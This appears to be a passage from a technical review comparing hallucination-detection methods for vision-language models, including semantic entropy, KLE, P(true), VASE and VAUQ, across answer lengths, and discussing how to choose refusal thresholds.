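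UMPIRE still came first under other correctness labels, including ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o judge. But that check used 3,000 questions from VQAv2, where most answers are a single word and wording matters least. EigenScore's good results need the same caution, because *The Illusion of Progress* found that, on text models, EigenScore beat semantic entropy under word-overlap labels but lost to it under a judge's labels.

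UMPIRE's probability term alone ranked the answers as well as the full score did, but not every probability-based score did well. Length-normalised entropy averaged only 0.701, and the probability of a single answer scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on the five image sets.

### Why answer length changes the best method

Seifi and colleagues tested two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL models, in three sizes per generation. They ran everything with three random seeds and grouped the benchmarks by the length of the expected answer:

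- Short answers: ScienceQA (2,017 questions) and MMMU (825), which are multiple-choice, and MM-Vet (218), which asks for a brief free-form answer.
- One-sentence answers: 200 questions from FSVQA, a set that asks for complete sentences.
- Long answers: LLaVA-Bench (60 questions), and MM-Vet again with an instruction to answer in detail.

The table gives the AUROC for each group, averaged over the twelve models.

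| Method | Passes | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maximum token entropy, separate run | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
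| KLE, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy does well on short answers because one or two tokens decide whether the answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, it also captures uncertainty that a small number of samples can miss. If the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all be that option. Semantic entropy is then 0, but token entropy still reflects the other 10%.

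KLE's narrow lead on short answers comes entirely from MM-Vet, where it scored 0.81 and token entropy scored 0.74. Token entropy was slightly ahead on the two multiple-choice sets, with 0.79 to KLE's 0.78 on one and 0.72 to 0.68 on the other. So KLE's nine extra passes seem worthwhile only when the model writes its own answer.

The best evidence for the effect of length comes from MM-Vet, because the models answered the same 218 questions briefly and in detail.

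| Method | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, separate run | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Abstention | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| KLE, ten samples | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Token entropy gets worse because single tokens carry little information about a long answer. Abstention gets worse because the instruction to answer in detail cut the abstention rate from 16.8% to 3.3%. P(true) improves because, according to Seifi and colleagues, a complete answer gives the model more to judge than a single word does.

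The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Average accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 54.6%, but the three Qwen3-VL models lost about nine points on average while the other nine models gained about two. Seifi and colleagues limited answers to 170 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL models hit that limit on almost every detailed answer, so some of their errors are probably answers cut off before they reached the point. These cutoffs can't explain the collapse of token entropy, though. For three models alone to lower the twelve-model average by 0.17, they would have to lose an average of 0.68 each.

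They also tested whether question format matters by removing the options from ScienceQA and MMMU and asking for the answer directly. The AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.76 to 0.79, and that of KLE from 0.73 to 0.81. They conclude that length matters and format does not, because the same methods stay near the top. That is broadly fair, but KLE moved from slightly behind token entropy to slightly ahead. Accuracy also fell from 65% to 36%, so each method had a different set of errors to find.

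The result for one-sentence answers is the least certain of the three. It comes from 200 questions in a single dataset, too few to give much weight to P(true)'s lead of 0.04 over KLE. Some of those questions also ask for an opinion. In the examples Seifi and colleagues give, models answered "unknown" when asked whether a person was happy or a cat was mad, and the reference answer was "yes". Abstaining on such questions counts as catching an error, even though the model's answer contains nothing made up.

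### P(true) improves with model size

The choice of method affected AUROC more than the choice of model did. Average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods. Across the twelve models, the average AUROC of three leading methods ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 71%.

Unlike the other methods, P(true) improved with model size. Its average AUROC over all benchmarks was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and token entropy stayed at about 0.67. On long answers, P(true) rose from 0.69 to 0.76, while KLE fell slightly from 0.75 to 0.72.

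AUROCs from different models are measured on different errors, so comparing two methods on the same model is more informative. P(true)'s AUROC was 0.07 lower than KLE's for the smallest models, 0.04 lower for the middle group and about the same for the largest. Seifi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at detecting their own mistakes.

This matters for compute, since P(true) takes two passes and KLE takes eleven. But the evidence for models with 26 billion parameters or more comes from only four models, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, strongly affects the comparison. Its overall AUROC was 0.75 for P(true) and 0.68 for KLE, while the gap for each of the other three was 0.01 or less. Qwen3-VL-32B is also one of the models whose long answers were usually cut off. If the model can detect that an answer is incomplete, P(true) may flag it for that reason, while KLE may not, because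 samples cut off at the same length may still agree.

### Does changing the input help?

Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the input reveals uncertainty better than sampling the same question repeatedly. Seifi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the input. Across all benchmarks, VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71 with ten samples. In a further test on part of the data, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.66 with reworded questions and 0.67 with no perturbation, with blurred images, and with both changes together.

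The results of the two studies conflict less than this suggests. Uncertainty-o's average gain on images was only 0.035, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance on two of its three image sets, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. Its large gains were on sound and point clouds, which Seifi and colleagues did not test. Their results cast doubt on whether perturbation helps with images, but don't show whether it helps with other kinds of input.

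The baseline's performance also differs between the comparisons. On MM-Vet, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.606 in the Uncertainty-o experiments. In the open-model comparison it averaged 0.69 with the same number of samples, above Uncertainty-o's own 0.635. Differences in models, labels or sampling temperature could explain this. Zhang and colleagues criticise sampling at a high temperature but don't state the temperature they used. Seifi and colleagues drew all their samples at temperature 1. Sampling at that temperature may already produce most of the variation that blurring the image would add.

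Another weakness in the original evidence for VL-Uncertainty is that its gain on MM-Vet was measured as the share of correct verdicts at a fixed threshold. Perturbation tends to raise every uncertainty score, so more answers are flagged as hallucinations. If most of a model's answers are wrong, flagging more of them raises the share of correct verdicts even when the scores are no better at ranking wrong answers above right ones.

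Lau and colleagues independently tested Khan and Fu's consistency method, which relies on rewording. Its AUROC averaged 0.683 across the five image sets, compared with 0.781 for semantic entropy, and was lowest on OKVQA, at 0.539.

Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), a 2025 method designed for medical images, uses perturbation differently and did better. It runs the model on both the original image and a noisy copy, then contrasts the two sets of answers to separate what the model gets from the image and what it would have guessed without it. With five samples, VASE had an average AUROC of 0.71 in the tests by Seifi and colleagues, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy. An altered image may therefore be more useful for comparison than for producing more varied answers.

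Zhang and colleagues tested a method they had designed, and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the open-model comparison, also helped develop semantic entropy, so neither comparison is entirely neutral. A better test would use the same models, questions and number of samples for both approaches, and choose the best temperature for each on separate data.

### Closed models and reasoning models

Most of these results come from open models. There is less evidence on closed models, and it is less encouraging. Uncertainty-o had an AUROC of 0.561 for GPT-4o on MM-Vet, only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Stated confidence and GAVIE both scored slightly below 0.5. Ghinassi and colleagues found that self-consistency had an AUROC of only about 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

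Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on GPT-4o, using LLaVA-1.5-13B to supply the embeddings and probabilities. They report that UMPIRE beat the discrete version of semantic entropy and GPT-4o's stated confidence on VQAv2, OKVQA and AdVQA. They found a similar pattern for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The models in these comparisons are all smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. P(true) worked better in larger models, which suggests that a stronger model might judge its own answers better. But P(true) needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

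The three studies also provide little evidence about models that reason at length before answering. The 170-token limit in the open-model comparison leaves almost no room for reasoning, and Lau and colleagues defer longer reasoning tasks to future work. They suggest scoring only the final answer in such cases, which would avoid the very small probabilities that long texts receive. But the written reasoning often largely determines the final answer, so the model could assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong answer. Only new samples of the whole reasoning would show whether the model might have reached a different answer.

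## Confident errors and harmless uncertainty

Suppose a photo shows a stop sign painted blue, and a user asks what colour the sign is. If the model answers "red" ten times out of ten, it makes a confident error: its semantic entropy is 0, but the answer is wrong. The opposite can happen when a photo shows a beagle and a poodle and the user asks, "What breed is the dog?" The model may answer "beagle" six times and "poodle" four times, so its semantic entropy is high even though both answers are right.

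The table shows how each problem affects a detector's results on 100 invented questions. The score is low when the sampled answers agree and high when they vary, in which case the system refuses to answer. In the first row, the model is consistent on 60 questions and gets 10 of them wrong. Its answers vary on the other 40, and it gets 25 of those wrong. In the second row, the answers to the 10 questions it got consistently wrong now vary. In the third, the answers to the 15 questions it got right despite varying are now consistent.

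| | Answers kept | Accuracy of those kept | AUROC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 60 | 83% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| No confident errors | 50 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| No harmless variation | 75 | 87% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Confident errors lower the left end of the rejection curve, where the system keeps only its most certain answers and AURAC gives errors the most weight. In the first row, refusing more questions wouldn't raise accuracy above 83% on average, because the confident errors have the same score as the consistent right answers. Harmless variation causes false alarms. Of the 40 refusals, 15 are on questions the model answered correctly.

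Confident errors are common. With a threshold of 0.3, the radiology filter tested by Wienholt and colleagues missed about 23% of GPT-4o's errors and 57% of GPT-4.1's, as calculated from their published counts. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate, but its answers varied less, so the filter missed more of its errors. Not all of the missed errors were the same in every sample, because a nine-to-six split between two answers also scores below 0.3.

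### Why a multimodal model repeats its mistakes

A multimodal model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors called visual tokens, and a language model, which generates the answer from those tokens and the question. Sampling adds randomness only when the language model generates words. The encoder produces the same visual tokens each time, so if they misrepresent the picture, every sampled answer starts from the same mistake.

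The language model can also produce a plausible answer while making little use of the picture. Because its training text describes stop signs as red, it may give "red" a high probability whatever the photo shows. Researchers call this a language prior.

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this harms detection using ViLP, a dataset that pairs the same question with pictures that fit common knowledge and pictures that contradict it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.832 on the pictures that fit and 0.484, slightly worse than chance, on the contradictory ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 0.684 to 0.445. Semantic entropy, EigenScore and stated confidence also performed much worse on the contradictory pictures.

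Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found evidence that the visual tokens contribute too. For misleading ViLP pictures on which Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, they converted each visual token into a probability distribution over words. A concentrated distribution suggests that the model has a definite reading of that part of the picture. Semantic entropy was high for the errors with the least definite readings and low for those with the most definite.

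*DOUBT*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is based on a similar diagnosis. The visual part of a model is often weaker than the language part, so the model repeats similar wrong answers and seems trustworthy. DOUBT therefore prompts the model to list the objects it recognises and then reason step by step from that list to an answer. This is meant to produce richer answers that refer to the objects.

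DOUBT also replaces semantic entropy with a score based on the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes how directions scatter around a central direction, as a bell curve does for numbers around an average. The paper reports that this score is more stable than semantic entropy with few samples, and that the whole method outperforms earlier detectors. But if the model lists "a red stop sign" every time, reasoning from the list will lead to the same wrong answer.

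Like Farquhar and colleagues, Lau and colleagues limit their method, UMPIRE, to confabulations. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats, for example because of faulty training data. Their AUROCs still include both kinds of error, since the labels record only whether an answer is right.

### Does the answer depend on the image?

One way to expose a language prior is to distort the image and see whether the model stays just as confident. VASE, the medical-image method that slightly outperformed semantic entropy in the open-model comparison, uses this idea. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, collect answers to a distorted version of an image and to mildly altered versions that keep its medical content. They then adjust the probabilities of the different meanings to amplify the difference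 between the two sets of answers, and take the entropy of the result.

Suppose a model shown a chest X-ray answers "pneumonia" nine times and "fluid" once, which gives an entropy of 0.33. A simplified version of the calculation amplifies the influence of the image by doubling each answer's share and subtracting its share for the distorted image.

- If the distorted image gives "pneumonia" ten times, the new shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy rises to 0.50.
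- If it gives each answer five times, the new shares are 1.3 and −0.3. Treating these as 1 and 0 lowers the entropy to 0.

Under VASE, an answer is more suspect if the model stays confident in it when the image is distorted. But VASE can still miss the most persistent errors. If the model answers "pneumonia" to every version of the image, the answers have only one meaning and the entropy is 0.

VASE's gains over semantic entropy are modest. *HEDGE* (2025), a separate comparison on medical images, found that VASE was usually better. With Qwen2.5-VL on a set of endoscopy questions, for example, VASE had an AUROC of 0.891 and semantic entropy had 0.876. But with LLaVA-Med on radiology questions, semantic entropy did better in one configuration, with an AUROC of 0.753 compared with 0.725 for VASE.

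VASE can also use twice as many samples as semantic entropy. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) used ten answers per question for semantic entropy and twenty for VASE. Seifi and colleagues list both methods at six passes with five samples. If that count leaves out VASE's runs on the noisy image, a fairer comparison is semantic entropy with ten samples, which did as well as VASE on average.

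*VIHD* (2026) changes the visual tokens inside the model instead of distorting the whole picture. It did better than VASE on three medical question sets and took about as long, at 11.6 seconds per question.

### Measuring how much the image helps

Park and colleagues avoid repeated sampling. Their score, VAUQ, compares the model's average token entropy for the full image, *H*<sub>full</sub>, with its entropy after they hide the most important parts, *H*<sub>masked</sub>:

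image information = *H*<sub>masked</sub> − *H*<sub>full</sub>

VAUQ = *H*<sub>full</sub> − α × image information

Suppose two answers each have an entropy of 0.2. Hiding the key parts of the picture raises it to 1.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With α = 1, their scores are −0.8 and 0.1, so the second answer, which barely depended on the picture, ranks as more uncertain. Entropy alone would rank the two equally.

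To find the important parts of the image, Park and colleagues add up the attention the model gave to each patch while writing its answer. They use the middle and later layers because the early layers often focus on the wrong region. On VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the region needed for each answer, hiding the most attended patches gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an AUROC of 0.778. Hiding the marked region gave 0.786, using a blank image gave 0.752, and hiding random patches gave 0.733. Hiding the relevant part therefore worked better than hiding the whole image.

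The results on ViLP show why VAUQ needs both terms. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Score | Pictures that fit common knowledge | Pictures that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 |
| Image information | 0.609 | 0.752 |
| VAUQ | 0.836 | 0.704 |

Over the whole dataset, VAUQ had an AUROC of 0.770 and took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 0.637 and 7.05 seconds for semantic entropy. With InternVL3.5-8B, however, VL-Uncertainty had a higher AUROC than VAUQ (0.674 compared with 0.652).

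The best weight α and the best share of the image to hide also vary between datasets. On CVBench, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, VAUQ had an AUROC of 0.732 with LLaVA-1.5-7B when its settings were tuned on CVBench, and 0.723 when they were chosen on MM-Vet. Both are above semantic entropy's 0.702.

VAUQ is better suited to detecting answers that ignore the image than answers that misread it. If a model mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle, hiding the scooter will probably increase the model's uncertainty. The image information is then high, so the wrong answer appears well supported.

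Removing the image made UMPIRE worse but hardly affected EigenScore in a test by Lau and colleagues, which also included noisy and black images. A score that uses the image should get worse with noise and worse still with a black or missing image, with about the same drop in performance for those last two.

UMPIRE followed this pattern, and semantic entropy did too, but less closely. Length-normalised entropy got much worse, but it did better with no image than with a noisy one.

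A score can fail this test and still rank answers well, as EigenScore did in the same paper. The model was given the real images when it wrote the answers, so the variation between answers already reflected the images. The test shows whether the calculation of a score uses the image, but not whether the score detects answers that ignore the image. ViLP tests that more directly, and EigenScore's AUROC there was 26% lower on the contradictory pictures.

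### Consulting a second model

If a model's samples contain no sign of an error, comparing them with a better formula won't reveal it. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this limits detection in text models. They sampled ten answers to each question and recorded how strongly each answer entailed the others. They then trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from these entailment scores alone.

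The network's AUROC on new examples estimates the best result any method could get from the same numbers. Xue and colleagues tested three models on two sets of factual questions, and in each setting the best existing method came close to this estimate. A better network might have raised the estimate somewhat. The limit doesn't apply to methods that use token probabilities or an altered image, since these add information.

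Xue and colleagues then sampled answers from a second model and measured how well they agreed with the first model's. If the second model were always right, this agreement would show how often the first model's samples were right. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the comparison raised AUROC by up to about 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third, averaged over the models tested. Even a second model weaker than the first could improve detection.

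To reduce computation, they use the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. Checking between 72% and 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset, achieved 95% of the gain. But this leaves the most consistent answers unchecked, including the most confident errors. A system meant to catch those errors should also check some of its most consistent answers.

The second model must also make different mistakes from the first. Entropy did worse than chance on ViLP's contradictory pictures for both LLaVA and Qwen, which suggests that both have strong language priors and might well give the same wrong answer, such as that the blue stop sign is red.

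### When the image allows several answers

A model's answers can vary because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the input leaves the answer open (aleatoric uncertainty). A model that can't tell a beagle from a similar breed could learn to do so with more training. More training wouldn't show which of two dogs a user meant, or what was written on a sign too blurred to read, because the model would need a clearer question or a better photo. Semantic entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number.

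Ta and colleagues designed Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE) to measure uncertainty from ambiguous images. In one of their examples, the reference answer is "bag", but the model outputs "pouch" in every sample. After they alter the image slightly, the answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

The method adds light random noise to the image ten times, keeps the question fixed and samples one answer for each noisy image. It then groups the answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*, and *d* is the distance in meaning between the typical answers of two groups, the score is:

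VSE = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub>*d*(*j*, *k*), summed over all pairs of different groups

This is the average distance between two randomly drawn answers, ignoring differences in wording within a group. It is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning.

Ta and colleagues keep the question fixed because rewording it can hide the effect of the image. They combined several rewordings with several noisy images and grouped Qwen2.5-VL's answers to ViLP questions by meaning. On average, 54% of the answers in a group came from a single rewording, compared with 39% from a single noisy image. Much of the variation that VL-Uncertainty measures may therefore come from its rewordings, although stronger changes to the image might have had a larger effect.

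Adding noise to the image also improved ordinary semantic entropy. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, its AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma3. Seifi and colleagues found no such gain from blurring, so the benefit may depend on how the image is altered or on the questions.

The paper's largest gain is less reliable. Ta and colleagues report that noise raised the AUROC of another score, SNNE, from 0.651 to 0.746 for Gemma3. But their main results list SNNE at 0.700 for Gemma3 and 0.651 for a different model, LLaVA-NeXT. With those figures, the gain for Gemma3 would be 0.046, and noise would have lowered SNNE's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.744 to 0.720.

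For Qwen2.5-VL on ViLP, VSE had an AUROC of 0.650 and semantic entropy had 0.535. Park and colleagues measured 0.641 for VAUQ and 0.520 for semantic entropy with the same model and dataset. Two separate groups found that semantic entropy was barely better than chance on these questions, and that taking more account of the image raised the AUROC by a similar amount. VAUQ achieves this increase without the ten extra samples. For Gemma3, however, VSE's AUROC was only slightly higher than semantic entropy's, at 0.665 compared with 0.660.

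Noise did not make most confident errors easy to spot, either. Among Qwen's errors with the most definite visual readings, noise raised semantic entropy by an average of 0.16. For comparison, in a set of ten answers, one answer that differs from the other nine raises it from 0 to 0.33.

VSE does not distinguish harmless variation from error. ViLP's pictures are misleading, but the questions about them have one correct answer, so high uncertainty is a useful warning. In the photo of the beagle and the poodle, both dogs would still be visible after adding light noise, so the answers would still vary and VSE would be high, even though either answer is right.

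A detector's score also depends on the choice of reference answer. If the dataset calls an object a "bag" and "pouch" is marked wrong, the detector gets credit for flagging an answer that many people would accept.

A system can sometimes find out why a model's answers vary by making the question more specific and sampling again. If the model gives the same answer every time to "What breed is the dog on the left?", its earlier answers probably varied because the original question was ambiguous. The system could then ask the user which dog they meant instead of refusing to answer.

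## Choosing a threshold for use

A system that refuses to answer when its uncertainty is high needs a threshold, and none of the three metrics supplies one. AUROC and AURAC summarise how well an uncertainty score performs across all thresholds, and ECE doesn't use a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad errors and refusals are for the people using the system.

### From costs to a threshold

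In the earlier example, an expert's check costs $1 and an undetected error costs $5, so the system should pass an answer to the expert only if its probability of error, *p*, is above 1/5. In general, the system should refuse when:

*p* > cost of a refusal / cost of a wrong answer

This rule requires a score that can be used as a probability. The table shows the ten answers from the AUROC example under two error costs, with each refusal costing $1.

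| Answers kept | Errors among them | Total cost, errors at $5 | Total cost, errors at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 0 | $8 | $8 |
| 3 | 1 | $12 | $9 |
| 6 | 1 | $9 | $6 |
| 8 | 2 | $12 | $6 |
| 10 | 4 | $20 | $8 |

If each error costs $5, a system that treats the scores as probabilities would keep the three answers that score below 0.2. One of them is wrong, so the total cost would be $12, compared with $10 for sending every question to the expert. Keeping two answers would cost the least. If each error costs $2, the rule gives a threshold of 0.5 and keeps six answers, which ties for the lowest cost.

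It is therefore safer to fit the threshold on labelled answers:

1. State the cost of a wrong answer and of a refusal. If nobody can put a price on an error, state the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given.
2. Label a sample of answers to the kind of questions the system will face, using the same model, prompt and number of samples. Compute the total cost at every possible threshold and choose the cheapest. With an error limit, choose the threshold that keeps the most answers within it.
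3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to fresh labelled answers. Report the error rate, the share of questions answered and the total cost on those.

The fresh answers matter because fitting favours thresholds that did well by chance. In the table, the cheapest threshold when each error costs $5 is based on two right answers. If 40% of such answers were wrong, two answers would still both be right 36% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a fresh set needs at least 59 accepted answers, all of them right. For a limit of 20%, 14 are enough.

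### Detection accuracy at a fixed threshold

VL-Uncertainty skips the fitting. Zhang and colleagues flag every answer with an entropy above 1, for all ten models and all four benchmarks, and report the share of correct verdicts:

detection accuracy = (wrong answers flagged + right answers accepted) / all answers

With five samples, an entropy above 1 requires at least three different meanings. If a question has only two options and the model always picks one of them, VL-Uncertainty can't flag the answer, even when the samples split three to two. Some ScienceQA questions have only two options.

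Detection accuracy also assumes a particular cost. A wrong verdict is either an error that the system accepts or a right answer that it refuses, and counting these gives:

wrong verdicts = 2 × errors accepted + refusals − all errors

The threshold with the highest detection accuracy is the cheapest one for a user who loses exactly twice as much from a wrong answer as from a refusal. The last column of the table above shows this user's costs. Each cost in dollars equals the number of wrong verdicts plus the total number of errors, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Keeping six answers costs $6, and subtracting the four errors leaves two wrong verdicts, or a detection accuracy of 80%. A hospital that loses far more from a missed error should choose a stricter threshold.

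When most of a model's answers are right, a detector can achieve high detection accuracy by never flagging an answer. Its accuracy then equals the model's base accuracy, while the accuracy of a detector that always flags equals the model's error rate. For the models that Seifi and colleagues tested on ScienceQA, never flagging would score 84.9%, compared with 85.7% for the best method.

Detection accuracy hardly separates good uncertainty scores from bad ones on ScienceQA. Maximum token entropy, computed from the low-temperature answer, had an AUROC of only 0.59 but a detection accuracy of 85.3%, while KLE had an AUROC of 0.78 and a detection accuracy of 85.2%.

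The same caution applies to the 92.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for InternVL2-26B on ScienceQA, which they present as a sign of the method's potential. Seifi and colleagues got 91.0% with the same model and benchmark using token entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.58.

Low detection accuracies can also be misleading. With Qwen2-VL-2B on LLaVA-Bench, VL-Uncertainty scored 70.0% and GAVIE, the baseline in which a second model grades the answer, scored 25.0%. Reversing every GAVIE verdict would have given 75.0%, which is higher than VL-Uncertainty's score. A table of detection accuracies should therefore include the scores for always flagging and never flagging. The main results for VL-Uncertainty omit them.

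### One threshold across several benchmarks

For each model and method, Seifi and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest detection accuracy on the pooled questions they also used to fit their probability maps. They then apply that threshold unchanged to every benchmark and call the resulting accuracy calibrated hallucination detection accuracy (CHDA). CHDA shows how accurate detection is when the mix of questions differs from the one used to set the threshold.

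The table gives the averages over the twelve models, in per cent. "Token entropy" is the maximum entropy from a separate run at temperature 1.

| Benchmark | Never flag | Always flag | Token entropy | P(true) | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 84.9 | 15.1 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 85.2 |
| MMMU | 45.8 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 66.6 | 58.5 |
| MM-Vet | 55.4 | 44.6 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 76.3 |
| FSVQA | 68.7 | 31.3 | 62.3 | 71.0 | 63.7 |
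| MM-Vet, detailed answers | 54.6 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 56.6 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Average | 61.0 | 39.0 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

P(true) ranked the ScienceQA answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its threshold did about 20 points worse than never flagging an answer. It had the best result on MMMU, where errors are much more common. Its threshold probably flags a large share of answers, which suits hard questions but causes many false alarms on easy ones. On FSVQA, where answers are one sentence long, token entropy and KLE also did worse than never flagging.

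Most methods' results on MMMU look better than they are. Some models got most of the questions right and others got most of them wrong, so a detector that always flagged or never flagged answers, whichever worked better for each model, would have scored 59.8% on average, and only P(true) scored higher.

The worst result came from using abstention to detect hallucinations by InternVL2-2B on ScienceQA, where detection accuracy was 15.9%. The model rarely abstained, so nearly all its answers had the same score and the threshold could only flag nearly all of them or nearly none. Across all the benchmarks, slightly more than half of its answers were wrong, so flagging everything was probably the best choice for the pooled questions. The same choice would have wrongly flagged about 84% of the answers on ScienceQA.

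A team can avoid much of this by fitting a separate threshold for each kind of question, if the system can tell the kinds apart while running. A single threshold is reasonable only if the team has tested it on fresh data from each kind and found that it works.

### Coverage at a risk limit

Coverage at a risk limit is the largest share of questions that a system can answer while keeping the error rate among those answers at or below a limit *r*. Detection accuracy doesn't show this share. Seifi and colleagues set *r* at 20%.

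The system can keep six of the ten answers in the example, because one error in six is 17% and keeping seven or more raises the error rate to at least 25%. The coverage is therefore 0.6. With a limit of 10%, the system could keep only two answers, because the third most certain one is wrong.

A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first. If the base accuracy is *a* and the system answers a share *c* of the questions, with *c* larger than *a*, it gives all the right answers and a share *c* − *a* of wrong ones. The error rate is (*c* − *a*)/*c*. Setting this equal to *r* gives the highest possible coverage:

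*c* = *a*/(1 − *r*)

If the result is above 1, the system can answer everything. For the ten answers, the ceiling is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, or 7.5 answers, so even with a perfect ranking the system could keep only seven.

The table compares the best single method with this ceiling, again at a limit of 20%.

| Length of answer | Base accuracy | Best method | Coverage | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | KLE | 0.51 | 0.78 |
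| One sentence | 68.7% | P(true) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Long | 55.6% | P(true) | 0.36 | 0.70 |

On long answers, the models could answer only about half as many questions as a perfect ranking would allow. Seifi and colleagues attribute this gap to wrong answers given with high confidence. An error rate of one in five would be too high for most medical uses.

KLE had a slightly higher AUROC than P(true) on long answers, but lower coverage (0.33 compared with 0.36). A team with a fixed error limit should therefore compare coverage directly.

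The figure of 0.51 for short answers is an average over benchmarks with very different results. KLE's coverage was about 0.95 on ScienceQA, 0.49 on MM-Vet and 0.08 on MMMU. An uncertainty score adds little on ScienceQA, because a model that is right more than 80% of the time can answer every question and stay within the limit. The ceiling of 0.78 is also slightly too high, because it was calculated from the average accuracy without capping coverage on ScienceQA at 1. Applying the formula to each benchmark separately, with that cap, and then averaging gives at most 0.76.

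Coverage depends more on the model than on the method. Averaged over three leading methods, coverage ranged from 0.20 for Qwen2-VL-2B, the least accurate of the twelve models, to 0.61 for InternVL3.5-38B, the most accurate. Across methods, average coverage ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. A more accurate model may therefore help a system answer more questions within an error limit than a better detector would.

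These coverages are also optimistic because they are defined using the threshold that works best on the same answers being measured, and finding it requires those answers' labels. The threshold for a system in use has to be set beforehand, so the system may exceed the limit or answer fewer questions.

### Choosing the score by answer length

No single method was best at every answer length, so Seifi and colleagues built a router that picks the method after seeing the answer:

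1. Generate the answer and count its words.
2. If it has five words or fewer, run the model again at temperature 1 and use the maximum token entropy. If it is longer, use P(true).
3. Convert the score into a probability of error, with a separate map and threshold for answers of up to 5 words, 6 to 60 words and more than 60 words. This puts the two methods on a common scale.
4. Ask the question once more with the prompt that allows the model to reply "unknown". If it does, set the probability of error to 1 and flag the original answer.

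| Method | Passes | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLE, ten samples | 11 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 70.2% |
| Router without step 4 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 72.1% |
| Full router | 3 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 74.6% |

The full router uses about a quarter as much compute as KLE, the best single method, and ranks the answers better. The whole gain in AUROC comes from the abstention step. Abstention is a poor detector alone, but it catches some errors that have low uncertainty on the other scores. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81 on short answers and from 0.72 to 0.79 on one-sentence answers, but only from 0.73 to 0.74 on long answers, where the models seldom abstained.

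However, coverage stayed at 0.48. Abstention probably caught mostly errors that a system with a 20% limit would have refused anyway. The router needs less compute as a detector, but it removes few of the confident errors that keep coverage low.

The router's lead in detection accuracy also comes partly from its three fitted thresholds, whereas each single method has only one for all the benchmarks. A fairer comparison would give KLE a threshold for each answer length too.

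Seifi and colleagues designed the router after seeing which methods worked on these benchmarks, so it needs a test on new ones. In the variants they tried, replacing P(true) with semantic entropy or KLE for the long answers changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 and roughly doubled the number of passes. The abstention step helped every version. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular combination of methods. The router needs token probabilities, as do the two scores it chooses between.

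### Testing whether the error limit holds

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measure how far a fitted threshold misses its target. They choose a target error rate α and find the loosest threshold that meets it on one set of labelled answers. They then apply that threshold to a test set and record the error rate among the answers given, *R*(α). Target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap over a range of targets, which they set at 5% to 30%:

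TCE = average of |*R*(α) − α|

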